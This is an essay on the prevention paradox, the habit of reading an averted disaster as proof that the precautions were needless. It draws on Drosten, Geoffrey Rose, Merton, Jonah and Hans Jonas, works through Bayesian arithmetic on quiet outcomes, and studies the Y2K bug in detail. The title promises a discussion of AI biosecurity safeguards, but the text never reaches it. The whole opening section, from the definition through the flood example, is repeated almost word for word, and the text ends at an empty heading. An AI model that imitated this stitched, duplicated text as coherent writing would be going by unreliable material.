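# The prevention paradox: how successful warnings come to look exaggerated, and what this means for biosecurity safeguards on AI models

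## What the prevention paradox is and what a quiet outcome can prove

The prevention paradox, sometimes called the preparedness paradox, is the tendency to read the absence of a disaster as proof that the precautions against it were unnecessary. It can arise wherever people act on a warning, because when precautions work, people see the expense and inconvenience but not the harm that was prevented. Writers have applied the idea to computer failures, the ozone layer and epidemics. It is now relevant to artificial intelligence too, because developers restricted what their models will do in biology before trials had shown that the models give an attacker much help.

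In the spring of 2020, the virologist Christian Drosten was advising the German government on COVID-19. He had developed the first diagnostic test for SARS in 2003, according to Fortune's *Five days is long enough for a coronavirus quarantine* (2020). In an April interview carried by the Malaysian health news site CodeBlue, Drosten said that Germans saw that their hospitals were coping and did not understand why their shops had to close, since they looked only at Germany and not at New York or Spain. "This is the prevention paradox," he said. Many Germans now regarded him as "the evil guy who is crippling the economy", and some sent him death threats. Comparison with places where events ran differently, which Drosten used here, is the main way to settle such a dispute. His comparison settles little on its own, because New York differs from Germany in many ways besides the timing of its restrictions.

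### Two meanings of one name

Epidemiologists had by then used the phrase for almost forty years to mean something else. The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described his paradox in a 1981 article on the lessons of heart disease for prevention. *Prevention, precision prevention and precision medicine* quotes his one-sentence version: a measure that does much for the population "offers little to each participating individual".

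In a hypothetical population of 10,000 people, 1,000 have a 10% risk of some disease and 9,000 have a 2% risk. The high-risk group has 100 cases, and the low-risk group has 180 because it is so much larger. A programme that halves everybody's risk prevents 140 cases. Yet a typical participant's risk falls only from 2% to 1%, and 98 out of 100 such people would have stayed well without the programme. Walsh, Wallace and colleagues, in *How many future dementia cases would be missed*, found the same pattern when they followed a population for 29 years. Most dementia cases came from people at normal risk, while most people at high risk did not develop the disease in that time.

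Rose's paradox can make prevention politically difficult. *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* explains that when a measure asks many people to change their habits to prevent comparatively few cases, taking part can feel unrewarding, and public support may be weak as a result. Drosten's complaint was similar, because in both situations nobody can point to the person the measure saved. This probably helps explain why people so readily applied the phrase to his situation too.

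Rose's paradox is about how a measure's benefit spreads over many people, so it holds even when everyone knows exactly how well the measure works. The newer meaning, unlike Rose's, describes a mistake in which people see that nothing happened and conclude that nothing would have happened without the measure.

The phrase took on its newer meaning during the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2016 a glossary for disaster planners, *Synergising Public Health Concepts with the Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction*, still defined the prevention paradox as Rose had. At the start of April 2020 the philosopher Maarten Boudry published an essay arguing that the better a society contained the virus, the less it would learn from the experience, and by the end of the month Drosten was using Rose's phrase for much the same idea. "Preparedness paradox" would be a clearer name, but it has also had another meaning.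 General Omar Bradley used it before a committee of the US Congress in 1949 to mean that the country could not do without military readiness, even though readiness was so expensive that it might bankrupt the country.

### Warnings that defeat themselves

The idea is much older than either name. In 1936 the American sociologist Robert Merton pointed out that a public prediction becomes part of the situation it describes, and so can change what follows. His example was Karl Marx's forecast that workers would grow ever poorer. Socialist preaching helped workers organise and bargain for better terms, which slowed the trend Marx had predicted.

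In a footnote to *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Merton (1948) calls a forecast of this kind a "suicidal prophecy". The essay itself is about the opposite case, a forecast that makes itself come true. Merton imagines a sound bank in 1932 that fails within days because a false rumour of insolvency leads depositors to withdraw their savings. He contrasts this with astronomy, where predicting the return of Halley's comet does not alter its orbit. Merton adds that the person who spread the rumour will cite the collapse as proof of having been right from the start.

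A self-defeating warning changes behaviour so that what it predicted does not happen. The warning then looks false even though it may have been true, whereas the bank rumour was false and came to look true. In both cases the outcome is poor evidence about the original claim, because the claim helped to produce it.

The Bible has an early version of the prevention paradox. God sends Jonah to tell the city of Nineveh that it will be destroyed, the inhabitants repent, God spares them, and Jonah is furious. Eagleton (1988), in *J.L. Austin and the Book of Jonah*, concludes that "the only successful prophet is an ineffectual one", someone whose warnings fail to come true. Eagleton also notes that Jonah did not think he had saved anyone. He thought God was too soft-hearted to have carried out the threat in any case, so the journey had been pointless. Jonah could not find out whether he was right,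 because the city would have been undamaged whether his warning had saved it or the threat had been empty.

The philosopher Hans Jonas made a moral argument out of this in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, a book about the duties that modern technology creates towards future generations, published in German in 1979. Jonas wrote that people prophesy doom in order to prevent it, and so "it would be the height of injustice later to deride the 'alarmists'" on the ground that things had not turned out so badly. *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* (Dinneen, 2014) quotes this passage and the sentence that follows it: "To have been wrong may be their merit."

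This seems right as an objection to mockery, because a quiet outcome cannot by itself discredit someone whose warning was meant to bring it about. The word "may" is important, however, because a warner who was simply mistaken will also have been wrong and can also say the warning was meant to help. Jonas's argument defends people whose warnings were heeded and whose hearers thereby escaped a real danger, but it gives no way of telling who those people are.

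Jonas had another reason for siding with the pessimists. He thought the stakes of modern technology were so large, and human powers of prediction so weak, that the prophecy of doom should take priority over the prophecy of bliss. His method, which he called a "heuristics of fear", was to imagine the worst in detail to learn what there is to lose. Dinneen places this between a good lie and a grim truth, because it presents the public with a grim possibility. Jonas even considered that leaders might one day have to resort to Plato's "noble lie", a falsehood told for the public good, though he hoped the truth could inspire people too. This somewhat weakens his defence of alarmists, because people who suspect that warners chose the worst case for effect have a sensible reason to discount what they say, before and after the event.

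The economist Alex Tabarrok gave the paradox its most recent name in *The Prophet's Paradox*, an extract from a 2025 paper posted on Marginal Revolution. He writes that "the more the prophet is believed beforehand, the less they are credited afterward." He notes that everyone blames the captain of the *Titanic* for hitting the iceberg, and asks how much credit the captain would have received for missing it. A critic of the paper had cited the ozone warnings of the 1980s as an example of exaggeration, and Tabarrok replied that the damage was avoided partly because of an international treaty.

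Jonas was concerned with justice towards the warner, while Tabarrok is concerned with what politicians will do next. If voters give no credit for disasters that did not happen, a politician does better by responding to emergencies than by avoiding them. Tabarrok finds this attitude built into official plans. The British public inquiry into COVID-19 concluded that the country's planning had concentrated on coping with the impact of a disease rather than preventing its spread. Conversable Economist's *Prepping for the Next Pandemic* (2025) cites an American example of the same neglect from the paper, warehouses full of rotting N95 masks. Tabarrok does not expect voters to improve, so the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Pandemic Preparation Without Romance* (2025) proposes measures that can work within ordinary politics, such as testing wastewater for viruses, keeping libraries of vaccines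 developed in advance, and setting up a dedicated pandemic fund.

In his formula, Tabarrok assumes that the prophet was right. That is reasonable in an essay about incentives, but whenever someone invokes the paradox in an argument about a particular case, the dispute is over whether the prophet was right.

### Three explanations of a quiet outcome

A quiet outcome is one in which a disaster that someone warned of does not occur, whatever the reason. Suppose forecasters warn a riverside town of a flood. The residents spend two days stacking sandbags, the storm passes and the streets stay dry.

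When a town lays sandbags after a flood warning and then stays dry, there are three possible explanations. The river may have risen above its old bank and the sandbags held it back, so the residents averted the flood. The forecasters may have overestimated the risk, and the river was never likely to rise that far. Or they may have been right that the storm had a good chance of flooding the town, but the rain happened to fall at the light end of the range and the flood was milder than feared.

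The streets are dry in each case, so it takes other evidence to tell which explanation is true. A water mark halfway up the sandbags would show that the residents averted a flood. If there is no water mark, the sandbags made no difference this time, but either the forecasters were wrong or the town was lucky. Finding out which would require checking the forecasters' method against many other storms.

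"Milder than feared" tends to drop out of public argument, I suspect because it is of little use to either side.

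## What the prevention paradox is and what a quiet outcome can prove

The prevention paradox, sometimes called the preparedness paradox, is the tendency to read the absence of a disaster as proof that the precautions against it were unnecessary. It can arise wherever people act on a warning. If the precautions work, the harm never appears, but their expense and inconvenience remain visible. Writers have applied the idea to computer failures, the ozone layer and epidemics. It is now relevant to artificial intelligence because developers have restricted what their models will do in biology before trials had shown that the models give an attacker much help.

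In the spring of 2020, the virologist Christian Drosten was advising the German government on COVID-19. He had developed the first diagnostic test for SARS in 2003, according to Fortune's *Five days is long enough for a coronavirus quarantine* (2020). Germany had closed its shops, and its hospitals were coping. In an April interview carried by the Malaysian health news site CodeBlue, Drosten said that Germans saw the calm hospitals and did not understand why the shops had to shut, because they looked only at Germany and not at New York or Spain. "This is the prevention paradox," he said. Many Germans regarded him as "the evil guy who is crippling the economy", and some sent him death threats. Comparing places where events went differently, as Drosten did, is the main way to settle such a dispute. His comparison settles little on its own, because New York differs from Germany in many ways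 besides its restrictions.

### Two meanings of one name

By then, epidemiologists had used the phrase for almost forty years to mean something else. The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described his paradox in 1981, in an article on lessons for prevention from heart disease. *Prevention, precision prevention and precision medicine* quotes his one-sentence version, that a measure that does much for the population "offers little to each participating individual".

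Suppose 1,000 people have a 10% risk of some disease and 9,000 have a 2% risk. The high-risk group produces 100 cases and the low-risk group produces 180, because it is so much larger. A programme that halves everybody's risk prevents 140 cases. Yet a typical participant's risk falls only from 2% to 1%, and 98 out of 100 such people would have stayed well without the programme. Walsh, Wallace and colleagues found the same pattern in a population they followed for 29 years (*How many future dementia cases would be missed*). Most future dementia cases came from people at normal risk, while most people at high risk did not develop the disease in that time.

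*Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* explains that Rose's paradox may weaken public support for prevention, because a measure that asks many people to change their habits to prevent comparatively few cases can feel unrewarding to those who take part. Drosten's complaint was similar, since in both situations nobody can identify the person the measure saved. That similarity probably helps to explain why people so easily applied the phrase to his situation too.

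Rose's paradox is about how a known benefit spreads over many people, so it holds even when everyone knows exactly how well the measure works. The newer meaning refers to a mistake in reasoning, in which people see that nothing happened and conclude that nothing would have happened without the measure.

The newer use spread only with COVID-19. In 2016 a glossary for disaster planners, *Synergising Public Health Concepts with the Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction*, still defined the prevention paradox as Rose had. At the start of April 2020 the philosopher Maarten Boudry published an essay arguing that the better a society contained the virus, the less it would learn from the experience, and by the end of the month Drosten was using Rose's phrase for much the same idea. "Preparedness paradox" would be a clearer name, but it has also had another meaning. General Omar Bradley used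 it before a committee of the US Congress in 1949 to describe a different problem, that the country could not do without military readiness but might go bankrupt paying for it.

### Warnings that defeat themselves

The underlying idea predates the COVID-era use of either name. In 1936 the American sociologist Robert Merton pointed out that a public prediction becomes part of the situation it describes, and so can change what follows. His example was Karl Marx's prediction that the working masses would grow ever poorer. Socialist preaching helped workers organise and bargain for better terms, which slowed the trend Marx had predicted.

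Merton (1948) called a forecast of this kind a "suicidal prophecy" in a footnote to *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*. The essay itself is about the opposite case. Merton imagines a sound bank in 1932 that fails within days because a rumour of insolvency leads depositors to withdraw their savings. He contrasts this with astronomy, where predicting the return of Halley's comet does not alter its orbit. He adds that anyone who predicted the bank's collapse will cite it as proof of having been right from the start.

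A self-defeating warning changes behaviour so that what it predicted does not happen. It then looks false, even though it may have been true, whereas the bank rumour was false and came to look true. In both cases the outcome is poor evidence about the original claim, because the claim helped to produce the outcome.

The biblical story of Jonah is an early version of the prevention paradox. God sends Jonah to tell the city of Nineveh that it will be destroyed, the inhabitants repent, God spares them, and Jonah is furious. Eagleton (1988), in *J.L. Austin and the Book of Jonah*, draws the general lesson that "the only successful prophet is an ineffectual one", someone whose warnings fail to come true. In Eagleton's reading, unlike the usual retelling, Jonah thought his journey had been pointless because God was too soft-hearted to have carried out the threat anyway. Jonah could not find out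 whether he was right, because the city would have been undamaged whether his preaching had averted a catastrophe or the threat had been empty.

The philosopher Hans Jonas made a moral argument out of this in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, which concerns the duties that modern technology creates towards future generations. People prophesy doom in order to prevent it, he wrote, and so "it would be the height of injustice later to deride the 'alarmists'" on the ground that things had not turned out so badly. He added, "To have been wrong may be their merit" (quoted in Dinneen, 2014, *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*).

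This seems right as an objection to mockery. If someone gives a warning in order to bring about a quiet outcome, that outcome cannot by itself discredit the warning. But the word "may" is important, because a warner who was simply mistaken will also have been wrong and can also plead good intentions. Jonas's argument applies to people whose listeners escaped a real danger by heeding them, but it gives no way to identify those people.

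Jonas also sided with the pessimists because he thought the stakes of modern technology were so large, and human powers of prediction so weak, that the prophecy of doom should take priority over the prophecy of bliss. His method, which he called a "heuristics of fear", was to imagine the worst in detail to learn what there is to lose. Dinneen places this somewhere between a good lie and the grim truth, because it presents the public with a grim possibility. Jonas even considered that leaders might one day have to resort to Plato's "noble lie", a falsehood for the public good, though he hoped the truth could inspire people too. This weakens his defence of alarmists somewhat, because people who suspect that the worst case was chosen for effect have a sensible reason to discount warnings, both before and after the event.

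The economist Alex Tabarrok supplied a more recent name in *The Prophet's Paradox*, an extract from a 2025 paper posted on Marginal Revolution. He writes that "the more the prophet is believed beforehand, the less they are credited afterward." Everyone blames the captain of the *Titanic* for hitting the iceberg, but Tabarrok asks how much credit the captain would have received for missing it. One critic of the paper had cited the ozone warnings of the 1980s as an example of exaggeration. Tabarrok answers that an international treaty was one reason the disaster did not happen.

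Tabarrok argues that if voters give no credit for disasters that did not happen, a politician does better by responding to emergencies than by avoiding them. He finds this attitude in official plans. The British public inquiry into COVID-19 concluded that the country's planning had concentrated on coping with the impact of a disease and not on preventing its spread. Conversable Economist's *Prepping for the Next Pandemic* (2025), discussing the same paper, gives warehouses of rotting N95 masks as an American example of unreadiness. The abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Pandemic Preparation Without Romance* (2025) proposes measures that can work within ordinary politics and do not depend on better leaders or reorganised agencies. These include testing wastewater, developing libraries of vaccines in advance, and setting up a dedicated pandemic fund.

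Tabarrok assumes in his formula that the prophet was right. That is reasonable in an essay about incentives, but whenever someone invokes the paradox in an argument about a particular case, the dispute is about whether the prophet was right.

### Three explanations of a quiet outcome

In a quiet outcome, a disaster that someone warned of does not occur, whatever the reason. Suppose forecasters warn a riverside town of a flood. The residents spend two days stacking sandbags, the storm passes and the streets stay dry.

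Perhaps the river rose above its old bank and the sandbags held it back, so the residents averted the flood. Perhaps the forecasters overestimated the risk, because the river was never likely to rise that far. Or perhaps they were right that the storm had a good chance of flooding the town, but the rain happened to fall at the light end of the range, so the threat was milder than feared.

The streets are dry under every explanation, so it takes other evidence to tell which one is true. A water mark halfway up the sandbags would show that the residents averted a flood. If there is no water mark, the sandbags made no difference this time, and the forecasters may have been wrong or the town may have been lucky. Finding out which would require checking the forecasters' method against many other storms.

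Public arguments tend to leave out the "milder than feared" case, probably because it helps neither side. In this case, the warner was right about the risk, but the precautions achieved nothing that time. People will call it a false alarm, and it was one in the sense that the threat would not have caused serious harm even without precautions, but that does not mean the warning was a misjudgement.

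Judging whether precautions worked requires an estimate of the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without them. Nobody observes this directly, but part of it can sometimes be inferred from a comparison group of people, countries or systems that faced the same threat and took few or no precautions. If the next town along the river stacked no sandbags and flooded, that is good evidence that sandbags kept the first town dry, provided that the two towns' banks were about as high.

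### What the arithmetic allows

Basic probability shows how much a quiet outcome should change anyone's opinion. Let p be the chance of disaster if nobody takes precautions, and let e be the fraction of that chance which the precautions remove. With precautions, the chance of disaster is p(1 − e), so the chance of a quiet outcome is 1 − p(1 − e).

An observer might give even odds to the view that the threat is serious, with p = 0.8, and the view that it is exaggerated, with p = 0.05. After a quiet outcome, the observer should use Bayes' rule and weight each view by how probable it made that outcome.

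If nobody took precautions, the chance of a quiet outcome was 20% on the "serious" view and 95% on the "exaggerated" view. A quiet outcome therefore lowers belief in the "serious" view from 50% to 20 ÷ (20 + 95), or about 17%. If precautions removed nine-tenths of the risk, the chances of a quiet outcome rise to 92% and 99.5%, and belief in the "serious" view falls only to about 48%.

| Fraction of the risk removed (e) | Chance of a quiet outcome if serious | Chance of a quiet outcome if exaggerated | Belief in "serious" afterwards |
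|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 95% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 97.5% | 38% |
| 0.9 | 92% | 99.5% | 48% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 50% |

The prevention paradox is drawing the top row's conclusion when the facts belong in a lower row. A quiet outcome is strong evidence that a threat was exaggerated if nobody acted, but very little evidence if people acted effectively. This evidence accumulates slowly. Ten independent quiet episodes of the same kind, each with e = 0.9, would lower belief in "serious" to about 31%.

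The last column never goes above 50%. A quiet outcome cannot make it more likely that the threat was serious, so a warner who cites one as vindication is also making a mistake. Even when the threat is serious and the precautions are excellent, there may have been no disaster for them to stop. Of the 92% chance of a quiet outcome in the third row, 72 percentage points come from disasters that the precautions stopped (0.8 × 0.9) and 20 from occasions when nothing would have happened anyway.

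The table also assumes that the observer knows e, and usually nobody does. Anyone whose prediction has failed can therefore say that the precautions worked, and the quiet outcome will be consistent with that claim.

Suppose that two people at first think it equally likely that some precautions were useless (e = 0) or very good (e = 0.9). One is certain that the threat was serious, and the other is certain that it was exaggerated. If no disaster comes, the first person should become about 82% confident that the precautions were good, from the quiet outcome alone. The second should move only from 50% to 51%. Both have reasoned correctly from their starting beliefs, and they now disagree about the precautions as well as the threat.

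An observer who gives even odds on both questions ends up with about 37% belief in "serious". So when nobody can tell whether the precautions had any effect, a quiet outcome counts against the warning, though much less than if nobody had taken precautions. That seems a fair default. To make a stronger case, a warner needs evidence about e that does not come from the quiet outcome.

Such evidence can come from looking at countries and firms that did little to fix the Y2K computer bug, measuring the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, or checking epidemic forecasts that had already allowed for people's reactions.

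### Deciding before the outcome is known

People must decide whether to act before they know the outcome. Precautions that cut the chance of disaster by a fraction e lower it from p to p(1 − e), a reduction of p × e. Multiplying this reduction by the loss the disaster would cause gives the average loss avoided, so the precautions are worth taking if p × e × loss exceeds their cost.

If the precautions cost 1 unit, the disaster would cost 100, and e is 0.9, the precautions are worth taking whenever p is above 1 ÷ 90, or about 1.1%. A believer who puts p at 80% should therefore act, and so should a sceptic who puts it at 5%. The sceptic may be right that the warning was exaggerated, but that doesn't change the decision. If the precautions cost 10 units, the threshold rises to about 11%, and only the believer should act.

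Under this rule, severity alone never justifies precautions. If they remove only 1% of the risk, they do no better than break even at a cost of 1, even when disaster is certain. If they again remove 90% of the risk and the loss is a million units, the rule favors acting once the chance of disaster reaches about one in a million, but nobody can estimate chances that small with any confidence. Jonas's preference for the prophecy of doom can lead to acting on such small chances, and a society that did so for every conceivable catastrophe would soon run out of money and attention.

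For moderate risks, though, following the rule means taking precautions that will probably turn out to have been unnecessary, which is easy to forget afterwards. At p = 5%, the precaution is well worth taking because it costs 1 unit and avoids an average loss of 4.5. Yet 95% of the time, nothing would have happened even without it. A government that took twenty independent precautions of this kind would spend 20 units to avoid an average loss of 90, and there would still be about a 36% chance that it had needed none of them.

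## The Y2K computer bug

The Y2K bug was a fault in the way many computers stored dates, which threatened to make them stop or miscalculate when 1999 turned into 2000. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars finding and fixing it, and the date passed with few serious failures. People have argued ever since about whether the spending averted a disaster. There is good evidence about what would have happened without the repairs, which is unusual when a predicted disaster doesn't occur. Engineers could set a computer's clock forward before 2000 and watch what happened, and some countries and firms did much less repair work than others.

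### How two-digit years went wrong

From the 1960s, programmers commonly left the century out of dates, so that a computer stored 15 March 1965 as 650315. Storage was expensive, and a punched card had room for only 80 characters. Alan Greenspan, who had written such programs himself, reportedly told Congress in 1998, when he was chairman of the US Federal Reserve, that it never entered programmers' minds that their work would last more than a few years. Martyn Thomas, a British software engineer who led the consultancy Deloitte's international Y2K work, recounts this testimony in his lecture *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017).

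A program that needs someone's age subtracts the year of birth from the current year. For a person born in 1965, a program using two-digit years correctly calculated 99 − 65 = 34 in 1999. In 2000 it calculated 00 − 65 = −65. Depending on how the programmer had written the next step, the program might stop, pass on a negative age, or drop the minus sign and treat a 35-year-old as 65.

Date comparisons failed too, because 00 is smaller than 99. A bank card that expired in 00 appeared to have expired already, and a program that sorted records by date put January 2000 before December 1999. An automated radio station in New Zealand kept repeating the 11 p.m. news from New Year's Eve because its software treated the bulletin with the highest year as the latest.

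Some software also had smaller date problems. Some programmers knew that years divisible by 100 are normally not leap years, but not that those divisible by 400 are, so they left 29 February out of 2000. Others had used 99, the two-digit form of 1999, as a code for "end of file".

Many of these faults appeared years before 2000, in programs that handled future dates. Marks & Spencer reportedly rejected a delivery of tinned meat in the late 1980s because its stock system read a use-by date in 2000 as 1900.

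Correcting a single date was easy. Programmers could expand the year to four digits, or leave the data alone and add a rule that, for example, 00 to 19 meant 2000 to 2019 and anything higher meant the 1900s. The hard part was finding every date and keeping linked programs consistent. In an oral history from Columbia Engineering, the Canadian programmer Peter de Jager says a bank might easily have more than 50,000 programs. One program's output was another's input, so changing one meant changing the next.

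### Why embedded chips were a separate worry

Embedded chips are small processors built into equipment such as lifts, pumps, medical devices and factory controllers. Owners often had no access to the software and did not know whether it used a date. If it did, they might have to replace the whole device. A British government report put the number of embedded systems worldwide at about 7 billion in 1996, and said around 5% had failed tests of whether they could handle the year 2000.

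A date fault in such equipment could do physical damage. At one aluminium plant, controllers calculated the date by subtracting the number of days already counted from 366. On 31 December 1996, the 366th day of a leap year, the result was zero, which the software could not handle. The system shut down at once and damaged the plant's equipment. Staff at a sister plant in Tasmania that ran the same software heard in time to switch to manual control.

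The Australian economist John Quiggin, a sceptic about Y2K before the event, thought that such cases had to be rare. He points out in *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005) that a brief loss of power, as when someone changes a battery, resets a device's clock. Equipment that needed the right date to work would therefore have failed long before 2000, and sensible designers avoided building it.

Testing bore this out, but only late. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the final report of the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, records that experts in late 1998 and early 1999 expected 2–3% of embedded chips to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, analysis of test results had cut the estimate to 0.001%. For 7 billion chips, that is a fall from at least 140 million expected failures to about 70,000. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), set up under United Nations auspices,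 later explained that even these "failures" often meant only that a machine logged the wrong date while it kept working.

### What people predicted and what they spent

De Jager brought the problem to wide attention in 1993 with an article in *Computerworld* headlined "Doomsday 2000". Forecasts later in the decade varied widely. Some people expected civilisation to end, including a few who hoped it would. Forrester Research predicted serious failures in critical systems at 300 of the world's largest corporations, according to Archives of IT. FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report* quotes Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the Senate committee, as saying in June 1998 that he did not know whether to expect "a bump in the road" or a major worldwide recession.

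By late 1999 the people in charge of repairs were much calmer, at least about their own countries. CBS News' *Clinton Y2K Concerns* reported that President Clinton expected "no major national breakdowns". De Jager had bought no survival gear, and spent New Year's Eve on a flight from Chicago to London to show he thought flying was safe. These people had therefore forecast a quiet New Year in the United States.

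Many expected worse problems in places that had started preparing late. In November 1999 Taskforce 2000, a semi-official British body, advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the New Year. The American and Australian governments announced plans to withdraw non-essential embassy staff from some countries.

Nobody kept proper accounts of the cost. The Senate committee collected several of the estimates below, and the others come from people and organizations involved in the work.

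| Who made the estimate | What it covers | US dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Management and Budget | US federal government | 8.34 billion |
| Commerce Department | US government and business | about 100 billion |
| International Data Corporation | United States | 134 billion |
| Gartner Group | United States | 150–225 billion |
| International Y2K Cooperation Center | Private organisations worldwide | 200 billion |
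| International Data Corporation | World | 320 billion |
| Peter de Jager | World | 300–400 billion |
| Martyn Thomas | World | 300–500 billion |
| A *Newsweek* journalist | World | 500 billion |

Thomas admits that his range is "not well evidenced", and the same could be said of most of the other estimates. The estimates also overstate the cost of the precautions, because organisations counted new equipment they would have bought within a few years anyway. The Commerce Department noted in 1999 that some Y2K spending brought such purchases forward.

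### What failed

The new year reached New Zealand and Australia first, and within an hour it was clear that nothing terrible had happened there. Quiggin writes that the most serious failure reported in either country was a bus ticket machine that printed the wrong date.

Later reports described hundreds of faults, nearly all minor. All 18 of the Hong Kong police's breath-testing instruments stopped giving results and took up to ten days to fix, according to the International Y2K Cooperation Center's *IY2KCC Summary Report on Y2K Glitches Experienced Worldwide* (2000). The Center also issued a global alert about kidney dialysis machines whose automatic disinfection malfunctioned, which could have passed infections between patients, although it heard of no injuries. The Pentagon could not process data from its intelligence satellites for two and a half hours, and it received only a trickle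 of data from five of them for several days. Thomas attributes this to a botched Y2K repair, so the precautions themselves did some harm.

The best-documented harm to individuals happened at the Northern General Hospital in Sheffield, which ran a screening service for Down's syndrome. Its software combined a blood test with the mother's age, which strongly affects the risk, but from 4 January 2000 it calculated the ages wrongly. The service told about 150 women, most of them over 35, that their risk was low when it was high, so they missed the chance to have further tests at the normal time. When staff found the error on 24 May, the women were between 18 and 35 weeks pregnant. Four of the women gave birth to babies with Down's syndrome and two others had late abortions, according to The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening*, which reported the findings of the official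 inquiry.

There were certainly more failures than anyone recorded. Organisations had no reason to advertise their mistakes, and the Senate committee noted that 32 countries had reported no incidents to the International Y2K Cooperation Center's website, although reliable news services had described many in those countries. Under-reporting can hide many small failures, but not a disaster as visible as a national power cut.

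### The case for fixing on failure

Quiggin believes that most of the money spent specifically on Y2K achieved nothing useful. He makes an exception for critical systems that must run continuously, such as navigation equipment in aircraft. For almost everything else he recommends "fix on failure", which means repairing faults only after they appear, as organisations do with most software bugs.

His main evidence is that countries and organizations that prepared little also got through January 2000 with little trouble. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and its head estimated later that year that only 15% of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. Much of eastern Europe did even less, and many small businesses and schools in English-speaking countries made few preparations.

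This is much stronger evidence than the lack of major problems in the United States, which had done so much repair work beforehand. Quiggin also deserves credit for publishing his prediction in September 1999, under the headline "Y2K bug may never bite".

Quiggin also argued from the timing of failures. Many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999, so their accounting software had already had to process the new dates. The Gartner Group, a consultancy, had estimated that 35% of failures would occur in 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Since nobody had reported a failure of a critical system in 1999, Quiggin reasoned that the best forecast for 2000 was also zero.

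That goes a little too far. Thomas says most companies aimed to finish repairs by December 1998, so the calm of 1999 also followed precautions, at least in part. Gartner also expected embedded chips to fail mainly at the rollover, so that risk could not be tested by watching for failures in 1999. But the argument has force, and Thomas drew much the same conclusion at the time. He says in the oral history that he was fairly confident because failures had not been multiplying as the date approached. He still filled his baths with water, because he thought a Y2K expert would look very silly if his family ran out.

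Quiggin argues that organisations spent so much despite this evidence because managers could be blamed, and possibly sued, if they skipped repairs and something broke. Nobody would sue them for repairing too much, and if nothing went wrong they could say that the repairs had worked. People selling new systems also stood to gain from the spending. Thomas reports that some suppliers refused to certify equipment that they knew had never contained a clock, which forced customers to replace it.

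### How unprepared the unprepared were

Defenders of the spending reply that Italy and the others were not really an untreated comparison group. The Senate committee thought outsiders had underestimated how much repair work took place in the last two months of 1999. Multinational companies repaired the systems in their foreign branches and pressed their host countries to do the same. Many organisations kept extra staff on hand or got past January by temporarily setting their computers' clocks back to an earlier year.

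Late starters also had an easier job. In 1996, repairs to a business mainframe cost $1 to $2 per line of code. Experts expected a shortage of programmers to push the price above $4 by 1998, but it fell to a few cents because software companies developed tools that found and corrected dates automatically. Suppliers had meanwhile issued corrected versions of common programs, and anyone could look up which devices others had tested. Young observed in *Reflection on Y2K* that even companies that began late usually beat the deadline.

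Spending figures give some support to this reply. The International Data Corporation estimated that in 1999 the United States spent $34 billion and Italy $2.5 billion. The International Y2K Cooperation Center divided such figures by the number of telephone lines, a rough measure of how many digital systems a country had, and got about $195 per line for the United States and $97 for Italy. By this measure, Italy spent about half as much as the United States, so it can hardly have ignored the problem.

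That comparison understates the gap in spending because it covers only one year. The same firm put total American spending at $134 billion, or nearly $780 per line. If Italy did almost all its work in 1999, as the late first meeting of its official body suggests, the true ratio was closer to eight to one. A gap that large still needs explaining, since the two countries had no visible difference in disruption.

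Quiggin's 2005 article considers two of the usual explanations. The first is that the unprepared countries had fewer computers that could fail. He accepts this for very poor countries but calls it absurd for Italy, and adds that countries with old mainframes and old programs should have suffered most if the standard account was right. The second is that late starters copied the work of early ones. He asks why, in that case, Australia did not also wait and copy.

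If Australia alone had waited, it might well have spent less, because large organisations in America and elsewhere had paid to develop the tools that later became cheap. If every country had waited, there would have been nothing to copy. Copying explains much less of the late starters' success with embedded chips, since nobody could inspect a lift with a software tool. If late starters could safely leave most of their devices unchecked, the early starters had probably wasted much of the effort they put into checking theirs.

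The most useful comparison is with systems known to have gone unrepaired. Government ministries in Zambia ran an unrepaired financial package that took its date from the computer, and the computers gave the year as 1983. Gambia's income tax system was not ready, and staff went back to paper. The power station at Ekibastuz in Kazakhstan had no money to replace its computers, so from 1 January its workers controlled the equipment by hand, watching 250 devices on each power unit. Unrepaired record-keeping systems evidently did fail, much as the engineers had predicted, but the catastrophe some people expected did not follow, because staff found other ways of working.

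### When waiting is cheap and when it is not

The best evidence for fixing systems only after they failed comes from small firms. Surveys cited by the Senate committee suggest that about 5% of private firms in Britain had computer failures, and more than 15% of small businesses in France had malfunctions in their finance, personnel or production systems. Few of these caused lasting trouble. Before the rollover, over 70% of American companies had said in surveys that they had already had Y2K glitches, and the public had noticed almost none of them. The President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, which coordinated the American effort, concluded from this that most such problems could be fixed without inconveniencing anyone. Quiggin reasonably replies that fixing problems after they appeared is what he had recommended.

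The Sheffield case shows how the approach can fail. In *Error handling in NHS screening programmes*, Chozos reconstructed how the hospital found its mistake. In January a maternity sister at another hospital noticed that the laboratory was reporting fewer high-risk results than she expected, and telephoned several times. The person who had tested the software for Y2K dismissed her concerns, and nobody logged them. From March a midwife at a third hospital raised the same concern and eventually wrote a formal letter. In May laboratory staff corrected two wrong dates of birth and saw that the calculated risk did not change. Nobody had called the man who maintained the software until then. He found and removed the bug in 37 minutes.

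The repair was as quick and cheap as Quiggin would have hoped, but the software had already done damage by producing plausible wrong answers for four and a half months. Fixing on failure suits a cash register that stops working, because the shopkeeper notices immediately and can write receipts by hand. It is dangerous when a system fails silently and people rely on its answers for decisions they cannot undo.

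Waiting until systems fail also assumes that enough programmers will be free to fix them. Programmers who can fix one payroll system in a day cannot fix hundreds that fail in the same week. In a reply to Quiggin's blog post *Y2K*, a software engineer who had worked on laboratory systems in Queensland made this point about hospitals. Samples spoil and some tests are urgent, so if all the instruments of one kind had failed together, the backlog could have harmed many patients.

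### Which dangers were averted and which overestimated

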